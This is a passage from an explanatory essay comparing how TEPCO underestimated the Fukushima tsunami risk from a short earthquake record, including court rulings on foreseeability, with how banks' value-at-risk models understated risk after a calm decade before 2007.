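In November 2010, TEPCO told a symposium that it had "assessed and confirmed the safety of the nuclear plants" with the 2002 method. Its estimate was again 5.7 metres, this time made up of 4.4 metres of tsunami and 1.3 metres of tide. Synolakis and Kânoğlu were puzzled that a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake just offshore gave nearly the same height. They also objected that TEPCO seems to have treated a tsunami like water rising in a bathtub, which is never higher than its level at the shoreline. A long wave that meets a vertical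 wall can climb to more than twice its original height. TEPCO told the IAEA that it had considered run-up in the 2002 study and that it made little difference, because the water would not reach the ground at 10 metres. That conclusion depended on the earthquake TEPCO had assumed.

### The flood of March 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power supply, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and a second about 10 minutes later.

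Published figures for the height of the water range from 13 to 17 metres, mostly because they refer to different things. The tsunami overwhelmed the instruments, so no one has a direct measurement. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* used the marks the water left to estimate a height of about 13 metres near the tide gauge. The marks were higher in places, because moving water piles up against slopes and buildings. They were at 11.5 to 15.5 metres around Units 1 to 4, and at 16 to 17 metres in part of the south-west. The government's figure of 14 to 15 metres was an early estimate. The earthquake had also lowered the ground by about 0.66 metres, which TEPCO's flood heights do not take into account. On any of these figures, the water was well above the ground at Units 1 to 4, and was 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around their main buildings.

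The IAEA suggests that the water was so high at Fukushima Daiichi partly because some sets of waves arrived almost together and reinforced each other. The fault that broke was so large that different parts of it sent out separate sets. This reinforcement did not happen at Fukushima Daini, about 12 km to the south, where the tsunami was about 9 metres high. The 2002 method did not account for waves combining in this way.

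The water disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators, many of which were in basements. It also flooded the switchgear that distributed power around the plant, so power brought in on trucks would have had almost nothing to connect to. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their batteries as well. The surviving generator, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, kept Units 5 and 6 safe. At Units 1 to 3, which had been running when the earthquake struck, cooling failed within hours or days and the fuel melted.

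The shaking also exceeded its design level. At Unit 2, the strongest horizontal shaking was about 25% above the level that TEPCO had set in a reassessment a few years earlier, and more than twice the original level. But TEPCO found no sign that the earthquake had damaged vital safety equipment, and the IAEA accepted that it had no serious effect on safety. Japanese rules made engineers design for seismic loads by several methods and use the most demanding result, so the buildings were stronger than the estimate of the shaking required. Flooding leaves much less room for error. A generator in a basement works until water reaches the entrance, then fails soon after the water gets in. The IAEA calls this abrupt change a *cliff edge*. Because of it, the same error in estimating an earthquake's magnitude can matter far more for flooding than for shaking.

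### Onagawa

Onagawa, a nuclear plant about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, was closer to the source of the earthquake, and the tsunami there also reached about 13 metres. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had started from similar evidence. In 1968, a committee of its civil engineers interviewed local people and, judging by the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, concluded that the largest near the site was likely to be about 3 metres. The design height in the plant's first licence was only 2 to 3 metres, no higher than TEPCO's.

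The committee then considered two older tsunamis, those of 869 and 1611. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that the committee did not know how high either had been at Onagawa. It still set the ground level at 14.8 metres, nearly five times the height that the local evidence suggested. The company kept updating its estimate, to 9.1 metres in 1987 with a computer simulation of the 1611 tsunami, and later to 13.6 metres with the 2002 method.

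In 2011 the ground at Onagawa sank by about a metre, to 13.8 metres, leaving less than a metre to spare. Some seawater still got into the basement of a reactor building through a pump conduit, but enough generators kept working to cool the reactors.

The table compares the four plants that the tsunami reached, using heights in metres from the IAEA and from Synolakis and Kânoğlu. The reference level at Tokai Daini differs slightly from the others.

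| Plant | First licence | 2002 method | Ground level | Tsunami in 2011 | Generators lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 2–3 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 13 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 3.1 | 5.7 | 10–13 | 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 3.1 | 5.2 | 12 | 9 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | none | 4.9 | 8 | 5 | 1 of 3 |

The 2002 method gave a sufficient height at Onagawa but less than half the necessary height at Fukushima Daiichi. This is partly because Onagawa is among narrow, V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, while the shore at Fukushima is nearly straight. The other reason is that the two sites had different records of past earthquakes offshore. For Onagawa, the engineers could use historical earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 off the Sanriku coast, to the north. These were smaller than the 2011 earthquake, but large enough to produce a wave of the right height on that coast. For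 Fukushima, the engineers could use only the 1938 earthquake.

A higher tsunami estimate helped save Tokai Daini, a plant about 100 km south of Fukushima Daiichi. In 2007, Ibaraki Prefecture published a scenario with a tsunami height of 5.7 metres at the plant, compared with 4.9 metres under the 2002 method. The owner built a higher wall around the seawater pumps and finished it on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami.

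Onagawa's planners relied on past events, as TEPCO did, but they looked at a longer period and a wider area, and they did not ignore older tsunamis for lack of local measurements. They do not deserve credit for a better forecast, because they had not calculated a height of 13 metres, and the sea would have flooded the site if the ground had been 2 metres lower.

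## Evidence outside the tsunami catalogue, and whether it should have been acted on

The coast around Fukushima Daiichi had no record of a great tsunami, but by March 2011 researchers had several other reasons to think one was possible. Some of the evidence was older than the plant. People still disagree about whether the evidence was strong enough to oblige TEPCO to act.

### Evidence available before 2002

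On 13 July 869, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami, known as the Jogan tsunami, over the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Historians knew of it from old documents. A 1974 catalogue of western Pacific tsunamis by Soloviev and Go cited 19 studies of it, the earliest from 1868, and put the earthquake at about magnitude 8.6. Synolakis and Kânoğlu use the catalogue to rebut the claim, common after the accident, that nobody had documented the Jogan tsunami until 2001.

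The old accounts were a poor basis for a design height, because nobody measured the water in 869 and the known damage was mostly north of Fukushima. Still, the civil engineers' 2002 shortcut formula gives an average local tsunami height of 10 metres for a magnitude 8.6 earthquake, equal to the ground level at Units 1 to 4.

In 1975, the seismologist Masataka Ando argued that large earthquakes on the same plate boundary vary in size, so the last large one may be smaller than the largest possible. He was writing about the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, and gave no probability for Fukushima, but his argument was a good reason not to treat the 1938 earthquake as a maximum. Ando's paper had 369 citations by the end of 2010, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that anyone applying his argument off Fukushima would have assumed a magnitude of at least 8.2.

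Geologists began finding physical traces of the Jogan tsunami around 1990. A tsunami carries sand inland, and if soil later buries the sand, geologists can find the layer and date it. The layer shows that the water got at least that far, but not how deep it was. *福島原発における津波対策研究会・中間報告書（命題１）* (吉岡, 淵上 and 飯野, 2015), a report by members of a Japanese society that studies failures, describes finds farther and farther south. Geologists found Jogan sand first on the Sendai plain, then in 2001 at Soma, about 50 km north of the plant. A 2008 government report described tsunami sand at Namie, only 5 km from the plant, apparently at a height of about 4 metres.

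TEPCO knew of the early research. In 1994 it cited a 1990 study of the Sendai plain when it told the government that the Jogan tsunami had probably been no higher than the one in 1611.

The same Japanese report describes two official exercises from the late 1990s. In 1997, the industry ministry asked power companies to consider tsunamis twice as high as their calculations showed, to allow for error. In 2000, TEPCO reported a calculated height of 5 metres for Fukushima Daiichi, or 10 metres when doubled, and noted that the seawater pumps would stop at 6 metres. In 1999, a government flood map showed water 4 to 5 metres deep on the seaward side of Units 1 to 4. The map was weak evidence, because its makers published only a two-page outline of their method, but it shows that flooding of the reactor site was already thought possible.

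### The long-term evaluation of 2002

In July 2002, five months after the civil engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion released an assessment of the Japan Trench that contradicted it. The assessment, usually called the long-term evaluation, concerned *tsunami earthquakes*, which cause much larger tsunamis than their shaking would suggest. The committee counted three near the trench since 1600, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Although none had been off Fukushima, the committee treated the whole strip along the trench, from northern Sanriku to Boso, near Tokyo, as a single zone, and concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere in it. It put the chance of one happening somewhere in the zone within 30 years at about 20%.

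The estimate of a 20% chance of another earthquake in any 30 years comes from counting three in about 400 years and assuming they occur at random times. If a quarter of them happened close enough to threaten the plant, it would face one about every 530 years on average. There would then have been a 47% chance of no such earthquake off Fukushima in 400 years, so the absence of one from the record was very little evidence that the area was safe.

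The Tokyo High Court's June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit by TEPCO shareholders details the weak points in the committee's reasoning. One committee member had published the view that an undersea landslide caused the 1611 tsunami, but excluding that event would still leave a 30-year probability of 14%. The committee's decision to put the sea floor off Fukushima in the same zone as the places with known tsunami earthquakes mattered much more. It based that grouping on a broad similarity in the structure of the trench. A physical argument against the grouping, given in TEPCO's 2012 accident report, is that the plates off Fukushima might be so weakly coupled that they slid past each other before enough strain could build up.

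Disaster-planning officials in the Cabinet Office objected before publication. They doubted that so little information could justify heavy spending, and would have preferred the headquarters not to publish. The headquarters published the forecast with an added warning about the limits of the data. In March 2003 it graded the reliability of its forecasts from A to D. This one received an A for the size of the earthquake but a C, "somewhat low", for both location and probability. Of the 18 forecasts graded, four received an A for location, nine a B and five a C.

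The Central Disaster Prevention Council, the cabinet-level body for disaster planning, excluded tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima from its 2006 plans. Courts have since counted this against the evaluation. But by TEPCO's own account, the council considered only earthquakes that had already happened, especially those that recurred. That rule would have excluded any unrecorded earthquake, however likely, so the council's decision was hardly an independent judgement that a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was implausible.

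### Expert opinion and the Sumatra earthquake

The civil engineers' society decided to deal with the evaluation in its research on probabilities and left its standard method unchanged. In 2004 it polled experts on whether tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. On average, the seismologists gave a weight of 0.6 to "anywhere" and 0.4 to the view that such earthquakes could not happen off Fukushima.

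TEPCO had meanwhile commissioned a probabilistic study of the plant from an engineering subsidiary. Analysts doing such a study draw a *logic tree*, with a weighted branch for each disputed assumption, then average the results. This study gave equal weights to the two views about the trench. In its December 2004 report, the subsidiary estimated that the yearly chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 was slightly less than 1 in 100,000. TEPCO staff presented a related study at a conference in Miami in July 2006. Japanese courts now call it the "Miami paper", according to a court glossary reproduced by the education and science ministry (MEXT, 2026). TEPCO maintains that the method was still being tested.

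Water rose above 10 metres at the plant within seven years of the 2004 report. If the report's estimate had been right, the chance of this would have been below 0.01%, so the estimate was almost certainly far too low. Averaging expert opinions did not help, because none of the branches included the earthquake that occurred.

The Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 should have drawn attention to that omission. It had a magnitude of 9.1 and broke more than 1,000 km of fault, in an area where large earthquakes had seemed to recur every 100 to 150 years. Seismologists began to discuss whether neighbouring segments elsewhere could break together. TEPCO reports that the general opinion was still that the segments off north-eastern Japan would break one at a time. Sumatra was strong evidence against treating the largest earthquake of the past few centuries as the maximum for a plate boundary, but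 it could not show which other boundaries could produce an earthquake that large.

The tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at the Kalpakkam nuclear plant in India, though the plant shut down safely. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and the power companies then studied the effects of flooding. According to 吉岡 and colleagues, NISA told the industry in 2006 that losing the pumps would lead to core damage, and asked for specific countermeasures.

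### TEPCO's calculations in 2008

In September 2006, Japan's nuclear safety commission revised its guidelines for earthquake design. Plants now had to withstand even an extremely rare tsunami if it was reasonable to assume one could occur, and NISA ordered owners to check their existing plants against the new guidelines. The commission didn't define "extremely rare", so TEPCO had to decide whether to include the earthquake described in the long-term evaluation in its check.

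Because the headquarters had not supplied a fault model, TEPCO's engineering subsidiary took the model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima, and varied its details according to the civil engineers' method. TEPCO received the results in the spring of 2008.

Published accounts give the height as either 8.4 to 10.2 metres or 15.7 metres. Both are correct. The lower range is the water level in front of the cooling-water intakes, on the seaward side, while 15.7 metres is the highest flood level on the south side of the main buildings. The table shows what engineers told TEPCO's management that June, with all levels in metres.

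| Place | Ground level | Highest water level | Depth of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaward side of Units 1 to 4 | 4 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Seaward side of Units 5 and 6 | 4 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| North side of the site | 13 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| South side of the site | 10 | 15.7 | 5.7 |

In this calculation, the sea reached Units 1 to 4 from the south, not over the front of the site. An unpublished TEPCO document from April 2008, which 吉岡 and colleagues describe, gives a water depth at the buildings that is only a fraction of the about 5 metres that arrived in 2011. The calculated height of 15.7 metres is close to the highest marks the 2011 tsunami left around Units 1 to 4, but the calculated flood was considerably smaller.

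On 10 June 2008, the engineers presented these results to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. They said they saw no seismological reason to use the 1896 fault as the model, but that science could not rule the earthquake out, and that some of the experts who would review the safety check wanted it included. They also showed him the 2004 poll. A wall would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out on its own, and it would stand on ground at an elevation of 10 metres.

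At a second meeting on 31 July, the engineers estimated that an offshore breakwater would cost several tens of billions of yen and take about four years. They warned that it might reflect waves towards neighbouring towns. Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter. He would keep using the society's existing method until it answered. The society received the formal request in June 2009 and had not settled on a fault model by March 2011.

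Asking for a better model was reasonable, but TEPCO took no interim precautions against the higher figure, so in practice it kept relying on the old estimate during the delay. An expert from the headquarters had told the company that it could take countermeasures or ignore the evaluation, but that "positive evidence is required if it is ignored". Staff who worked on the calculation later said they had thought its result unrealistic, partly because the civil engineers' method was supposed to be cautious already.

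Among other companies, the owner of Tokai Daini was considering measures on the assumption that the evaluation was right, while Tohoku Electric, the owner of Onagawa, intended to ask experts to support leaving it out.

### Okamura's question

In October 2008, the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper with two possible models of the Jogan earthquake, based on sand from the Sendai and Ishinomaki plains. TEPCO ran both in December. Published figures for the resulting tsunami heights range from 7.8 to 9.2 metres, below the main buildings but well above the level at which the pumps would fail. The standard method required TEPCO to vary the details of the fault, which it had not done. TEPCO acknowledged in a note on its results table that doing so would add 20 to 30%, which would have taken the highest figure to between 11 and 12 metres.

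NISA's expert panel met on 24 June 2009 to review TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety. Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami researcher at a government institute, asked why the company had not mentioned the Jogan earthquake at all. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) quotes him as saying, "I find it unacceptable." TEPCO replied that the 1938 earthquake was representative for shaking, which was what the interim report covered. NISA said that tsunamis belonged in the final report, which TEPCO had been due to submit that month but had postponed without setting a new date.

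TEPCO then searched for tsunami sand along the Fukushima coast. It found Jogan deposits up to a height of about 4 metres in the north of the prefecture and none in the south, from Tomioka to Iwaki. The company took this as a sign that Satake's models needed more work. That may have been right, but sand survives only where the land is low enough to flood and nobody has disturbed it. A high cliff had stood at the site of the plant before TEPCO removed most of it, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist's remark that, because of the cliff, there would naturally be no trace of a large tsunami there.

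On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO gave NISA the results based on the long-term evaluation, which it had obtained almost three years earlier. According to Kageyama, TEPCO promised a new assessment of the plant by October.

### Whether anyone needed to foresee a magnitude 9

TEPCO's main defence, which seems broadly true, is that nobody expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan. The headquarters did not forecast one in 2002 or in an update two months before the disaster. An expert committee of the Central Disaster Prevention Council later concluded that several hundred years of earthquake history would not have been enough to predict it.

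Synolakis and Kânoğlu still call the accident preventable, because they think international practice already required a larger design earthquake. Since 2002, the IAEA had recommended considering earthquakes within 150 km of a plant, and in 2010 it extended the distance to 300 km.

Their conclusion does not depend on anyone predicting a magnitude 9 earthquake. TEPCO's own calculation showed that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the wrong place would flood the site, and the smaller Jogan tsunami would have stopped the pumps. Uncertainty about the largest possible earthquake was therefore no reason to leave the plant exposed to smaller ones. However, they make a stronger case that TEPCO should have acted than that acting would have prevented the accident. A modest wall on the south side would have matched the 2008 calculation but failed in 2011, when water also came over the front. The protection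 from watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have depended much less on the details of the forecast.

People easily exaggerate the strength of a warning after it has come true. The expert poll, the 15.7-metre result and Okamura's complaint all date from before the disaster, but hindsight may well have affected which warnings people remember. Five of the headquarters' 18 forecasts had a C for location, and hardly anyone now discusses the other four. The best protection against this bias is to look at how informed people treated the same evidence at the time. Seismologists leaned slightly towards the evaluation, and the power companies were divided. This suggests that the evidence was credible but contested, which is weaker than its advocates now tend to claim but much stronger than TEPCO's treatment of it implied.

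### How reliable the courts required the evidence to be

Japanese courts have disagreed about how good such evidence must be before someone has a duty to act on it. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found that the long-term evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it. It held that nuclear operators had to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote.

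The Tokyo High Court reversed this on 6 June 2025. It agreed that a severe accident could threaten the country's survival and that operators had a social duty to prevent one. But it held that directors are personally liable only if a tsunami was foreseeable enough to create a legal duty to act. The court also considered the company's obligation to supply electricity, and found that the tsunami had not been foreseeable enough, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).

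The criminal case against Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, ended three months earlier. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld their acquittals, finding that the evaluation did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. The court cited the low reliability grades, the lack of positive support for treating the trench as one zone, and the fact that other public bodies had not adopted the evaluation in full.

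The standard in that case was high because the prosecution said the executives should have shut the plant down. The prosecutors did not argue that TEPCO could have finished a seawall in time, which left a shutdown as the only way to avoid the accident. The appeal court had reasoned that how foreseeable the accident had to be depended on the precaution, and that a shutdown is a drastic one. The acquittals therefore don't settle whether the same evidence was strong enough to require watertight doors.

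Koichi Kusano, one of the Supreme Court judges, agreed with the acquittals but suggested a less demanding duty. He wrote that TEPCO should have promptly reported the 15.7-metre result to the government, which could then have ordered protection. The reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and might not have been allowed to restart until the protection was complete, so they could have been off when the tsunami came. He conceded that the government might not have given the order. An advantage of his argument is that a company can report a calculation without believing it.

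Rulings on the state's liability have depended largely on whether intervention would have prevented the accident. In June 2022, the Supreme Court cleared the government by three votes to one, although it considered the calculation based on the evaluation reasonable, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. In January 2024, the Tokyo High Court found no proof that regulation would have prevented the accident, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice (2024). It also found that an earthquake the size of Jogan's had not made a tsunami above ground level foreseeable. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reported that the Osaka District Court also cleared the state on 2 September 2026 but ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees a total of about 90 million yen. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported another order against TEPCO that October. Japanese law makes nuclear operators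 liable for damage whether or not they were at fault, so such payments are not in themselves evidence that the tsunami was foreseeable.

A designer has to decide before the event, and can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court needs to punish someone. Suppose a wall costing 50 billion yen would have prevented the accident for ten years, and that without it a quarter of the earthquakes described in the evaluation would have caused the accident. With the poll's 60% weight on the evaluation, the chance of the accident in those ten years was about 1.1%. Multiplying that by the district court's damage figure of 13.3 trillion yen gives an expected loss of about 150 billion yen, three times the cost of the wall. With the 2004 study's figure of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is only 1.3 billion yen, far less than the wall would cost.

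The choice thus depended heavily on whether to trust the very low probability. In June 2008 Muto had rightly asked his engineers how reliable their probability estimates were. TEPCO regarded the method behind them as unfinished, and no one could have checked a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year against four centuries of earthquake records.

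## How value at risk learned from a calm decade

TEPCO's earthquake record covered about 400 years, while banks estimated their trading risk from a few years of market prices at most. Banks recalculated this estimate every day, and international rules tied it to the capital they had to hold against trading losses.

### From a daily report to an international rule

Measures resembling value at risk are older than the name. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) starts its account in 1922. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015), in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*, regard work at Bankers Trust in the 1980s as the first that a modern risk manager would accept as VaR. After the 1987 crash, JP Morgan did much to spread the method, starting with a daily report for its chairman, the "4:15 Report". The bank published its internal method, called RiskMetrics,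 in October 1994, according to RiskMetrics Group's *Return to RiskMetrics*. From 1998, RiskMetrics was also the name of an independent company that advised on the method.

Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, wrote in the mid-1990s that practitioners and regulators had taken about two years to accept VaR as the right way to measure risk. She warned that relying on it too much could give risk managers a false sense of security.

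In 1993, the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks should hold against trading losses. Banks replied that their own models were more accurate, so the committee asked 15 banks to calculate the VaR of an identical portfolio of about 350 positions. *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) describes the answers as quite disparate. Even after the committee allowed for misunderstandings and for different ways of handling options, only slightly over half were close together. One reason was that some banks used a few months of past data and others used several years.

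The committee wrote that a short window could give "a very low measure of risk" if it coincided with an unusually long stable period. But a long window responds slowly when markets change, so the committee considered making banks calculate VaR over both a long and a short window and use the higher figure. It dropped this proposal as not worth the cost, and the final rules, summarised in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), required only a window of at least one year. The proposal would probably have made little difference in 2007, because its long window also had to cover only one year, and both windows would have been calm.

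Under the final rules, a bank had to calculate its 99% VaR over ten days, then hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's figure and three times the average over the last 60 days. Most banks could estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, so the requirement was usually about 9.5 times the average one-day VaR. The committee included the factor of three partly because market moves have fat tails and the past is not always a good guide to the future.

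Banks complained that the factor was too high. It was a larger margin than most engineers add to a recorded flood, but it was a fixed multiple of VaR, so a calm window that halved the VaR also halved the capital. Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*, argued that most methods underestimated VaR and that the rules could encourage banks to underestimate it as much as possible. The Basel Committee revised its *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) in 1997 and 2005, but the one-year minimum was still in force when the crisis began.

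### A historical simulation, step by step

The most common way to calculate VaR is *historical simulation*, which applies past market moves to today's portfolio. Suppose a bank holds $60 million of shares and $40 million of bonds, and uses market moves from the past 500 trading days, or about two years. The prices of the shares and the bonds are its *risk factors*, the market prices or rates whose changes the model uses to calculate gains and losses. A large bank may have several thousand risk factors.

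For each of the 500 days, the bank looks up how much shares and bonds moved and applies those moves to what it owns today, regardless of what it owned then. On one of the days, shares fell by 2% and bonds rose by 0.5%. The same moves today would lose the bank $1.2 million on its shares and gain it $0.2 million on its bonds, a net loss of $1 million. The bank then ranks the 500 results from worst to best. Since 1% of 500 is five, the 99% one-day VaR is approximately the fifth-worst result. If the five largest losses are $2.4 million, $2.1 million, $1.9 million, $1.8 million and $1.7 million, the VaR is $1.7 million.

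Now suppose a crisis causes large losses on five days in a row, the bank keeps the same holdings, and each new day replaces an old, uneventful one in the window. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars.

| Day of the crisis | VaR that morning | Loss that day | VaR the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
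| 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Each of the five days is an *exception*, a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR forecast. The first loss is more than three times the forecast, yet it raises the VaR by only 6%, because it moves the other losses down just one place in the ranking. On the fifth day the VaR jumps to twice its original level, because crisis losses now fill the top five places. About two years later, when the first crisis loss leaves the window, the VaR will drop again even if the bank's risks have not changed.

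Something similar happened in the stock market crash of October 1987. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, calculated the VaR that historical simulation would have given for an investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with a window of 250 days. The VaR on the day after the crash was almost the same as on the day itself. A variant that gives recent days more weight raised the VaR to the size of the crash. But an investor who had bet on falling prices made a large profit in the crash, so the variant did not raise that investor's VaR, and the market's partial recovery then caused losses above the VaR on each of the next two days.

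As Gurrola-Perez and Murphy point out, a simple historical simulation cannot produce a VaR higher than the loss on the worst day in its window. The main alternative, which RiskMetrics used, assumes that market moves follow a bell curve and calculates VaR from their standard deviations and correlations. The result can exceed the worst loss in the window, but the standard deviations still come from that window. In its test of 15 banks, the Basel Committee found no systematic difference between the results of the two methods.

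### Losses beyond the threshold

If the worst loss in the example had been $50 million instead of $2.4 million, the VaR would still have been $1.7 million, because VaR marks only the point where the worst 1% of days begins.

This was less of a problem in the early years. According to Gurrola-Perez and Murphy, the gains and losses of large dealers were then often close to a bell curve, and the maximum possible loss was too unlikely to be a useful measure. With a bell curve, the VaR also indicates roughly how bad the worst days will be, because the average loss on an exception is only about 15% above the VaR. With a power-law tail, it would be 50% above the VaR for an exponent of 3 and 100% above for an exponent of 2.

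VaR can also miss a risk that someone takes on deliberately. A trader could sell insurance against a market move that happens on one day in 200. The premiums would arrive steadily, while the payouts would fall almost entirely within the 1% of days that VaR excludes.

The Basel Committee acknowledged in 1995 that even a 99% VaR excluded extreme market conditions. It also required banks to run stress tests, and suggested a repeat of the 1987 crash as one scenario. But Youngman reports in *Procyclicality and Value at Risk*, a 2009 article for the Bank of Canada, that many banks' trading losses in the crisis were well above their VaR estimates and exceeded even the losses in their stress scenarios.

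### What the calm decade left out

Haldane called the years from 1998 to 2007 the "Golden Decade" and compared them with British records going back to 1857 for the economy and about 300 years for share prices. The table shows the standard deviation of each series, in percentage points.

| UK series | 1998–2007 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
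| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Earnings growth | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Monthly change in share prices | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Economic growth was about four times as variable over the long run as in the decade before the crisis. Haldane's example of the 1-in-25-year recession comes from the same comparison.

The last row shows that share prices were, surprisingly, exactly as variable in the calm decade as over three centuries, but the decade lacked extreme months. Haldane measured this with *kurtosis*, a statistic that rises with the fatness of the tails, and found it 16 times higher in the long series. The three worst months were September and October 1720, when the South Sea bubble burst, and October 1987. On the bell curve that fits 1998 to 2007, they were falls of 12.7, 6.9 and 6.5 standard deviations, and even the smallest would be expected less than once in a billion years.

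But most decades since 1700 contained none of those months either. A bank that estimated its risk from ten years of share prices would have missed them in almost any period, however turbulent. The calm before 2007 explains why forecasts of recession and unemployment were too mild, but ten years of share prices would have been too short a record even without that calm.

A bank could have objected in 2007 that the long series covered two world wars and an economy very unlike the current one. Haldane's comparison shows how much the estimates depended on the choice of record, though it can't prove that the longer record was the right one to use.

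He also calculated a VaR for several large British banks from the returns on their own shares, first with data up to July 2007 and then with the crisis included. The extra months raised the figure by almost 60% on average, and more than doubled it for some banks. The banks used different figures for their trading. His were 90% VaRs, which leave out the worst tenth of outcomes. Adding the crisis would normally affect a 99% VaR more, because it leaves out only the worst hundredth.

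The effect on rare losses is clearest in the price of insurance. A *put option* on shares pays its owner if they fall below an agreed level. Haldane priced such options for mid-2007 using share returns from the calm decade, then using the long record. For an option that pays as soon as shares fall below their current price, the calm decade's returns gave a premium about 45% too low. For one that pays only after a fall of more than 50%, the premium was nearly 90% too low, so the seller would have needed to charge almost ten times as much.

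In another of Haldane's examples, an insurer sells a five-year option in June 2007 that pays if British shares fall by more than 40%. By February 2009, getting out of that contract would have cost about 60 times the premium. He attributed roughly half of the loss to the original mispricing. The figures are illustrative, since actual sellers did not necessarily set their prices this way, but he considered the trades very similar to ones several insurers had made. By then, the American insurer AIG had lost more than $60 billion on contracts that insured bonds and loans against default.

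### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007, a large hedge fund run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often losses of various sizes should occur if they follow a bell curve.

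| Loss of at least | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days |
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years |
| 4 standard deviations | 126 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 13,932 years |
| 7 standard deviations | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Some commentators at the time described a 25-standard deviation loss as a once-in-100,000-years event, which is too short by a factor of about 10¹³⁰.

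The remark fails as a defence, though Viniar may have meant only to convey astonishment. Suppose an analyst was almost certain of the bell curve, and gave a one-in-a-million chance to a rival model in which a 25-standard deviation day happens once in 1,000 years. After one such day, the rival would be about 10¹²⁶ times as likely as the bell curve. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* makes the same argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Taleb recalls hearing at least two of its partners excuse the loss as a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. He compares this to measuring a table with a ruler of doubtful accuracy, where a sufficiently odd result is evidence about the ruler rather than the table.

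Dowd and colleagues considered the objection that real markets have fat tails, but dismissed it, arguing that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would be negligible. A fat tail can raise the probability by more than that. Under one standard fat-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a 25-standard-deviation daily loss should happen about once every 300 years. Several such losses on consecutive days would still be practically impossible if the days were independent.

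The standard deviation itself is probably also part of the explanation, because Goldman would have had to estimate it from past data. If market moves had become ten times larger than in that data, a loss of 25 old standard deviations would be only 2.5 new ones. A bell curve produces a loss that large about once every 161 days. Large moves also tend to cluster, so several such days in a row would be unsurprising.

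The British economist John Kay noted in 2015 that Viniar's successor had described the Swiss franc's jump that January as a move of more than 20 standard deviations. Until then, Switzerland's central bank had kept the franc from rising above a set rate against the euro. Prices from those years moved very little and could not be used to predict what would happen if the bank stopped.

### Disaster myopia

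Haldane took the term "disaster myopia", meaning the tendency to underestimate the chance of rare disasters, from Guttentag and Herring's *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986). The paper is about lending to foreign countries in the 1970s. When the debt crisis broke in 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their shareholders' equity to five countries that were having trouble repaying.

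They attribute the bias to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, which gets harder as time passes since the last one, and they save attention by ignoring very low probabilities.

A falling estimate can be reasonable. Someone who knew only that nine years had passed without a crisis would, by Laplace's rule of succession, put the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 11, and after 20 quiet years at 1 in 22. The mistake is to ignore the crises that came before the quiet years. A VaR model with a three-year window does this automatically, because it gives no weight to anything more than three years old. This is why Haldane described many banks' models as "pre-programmed to induce disaster myopia".

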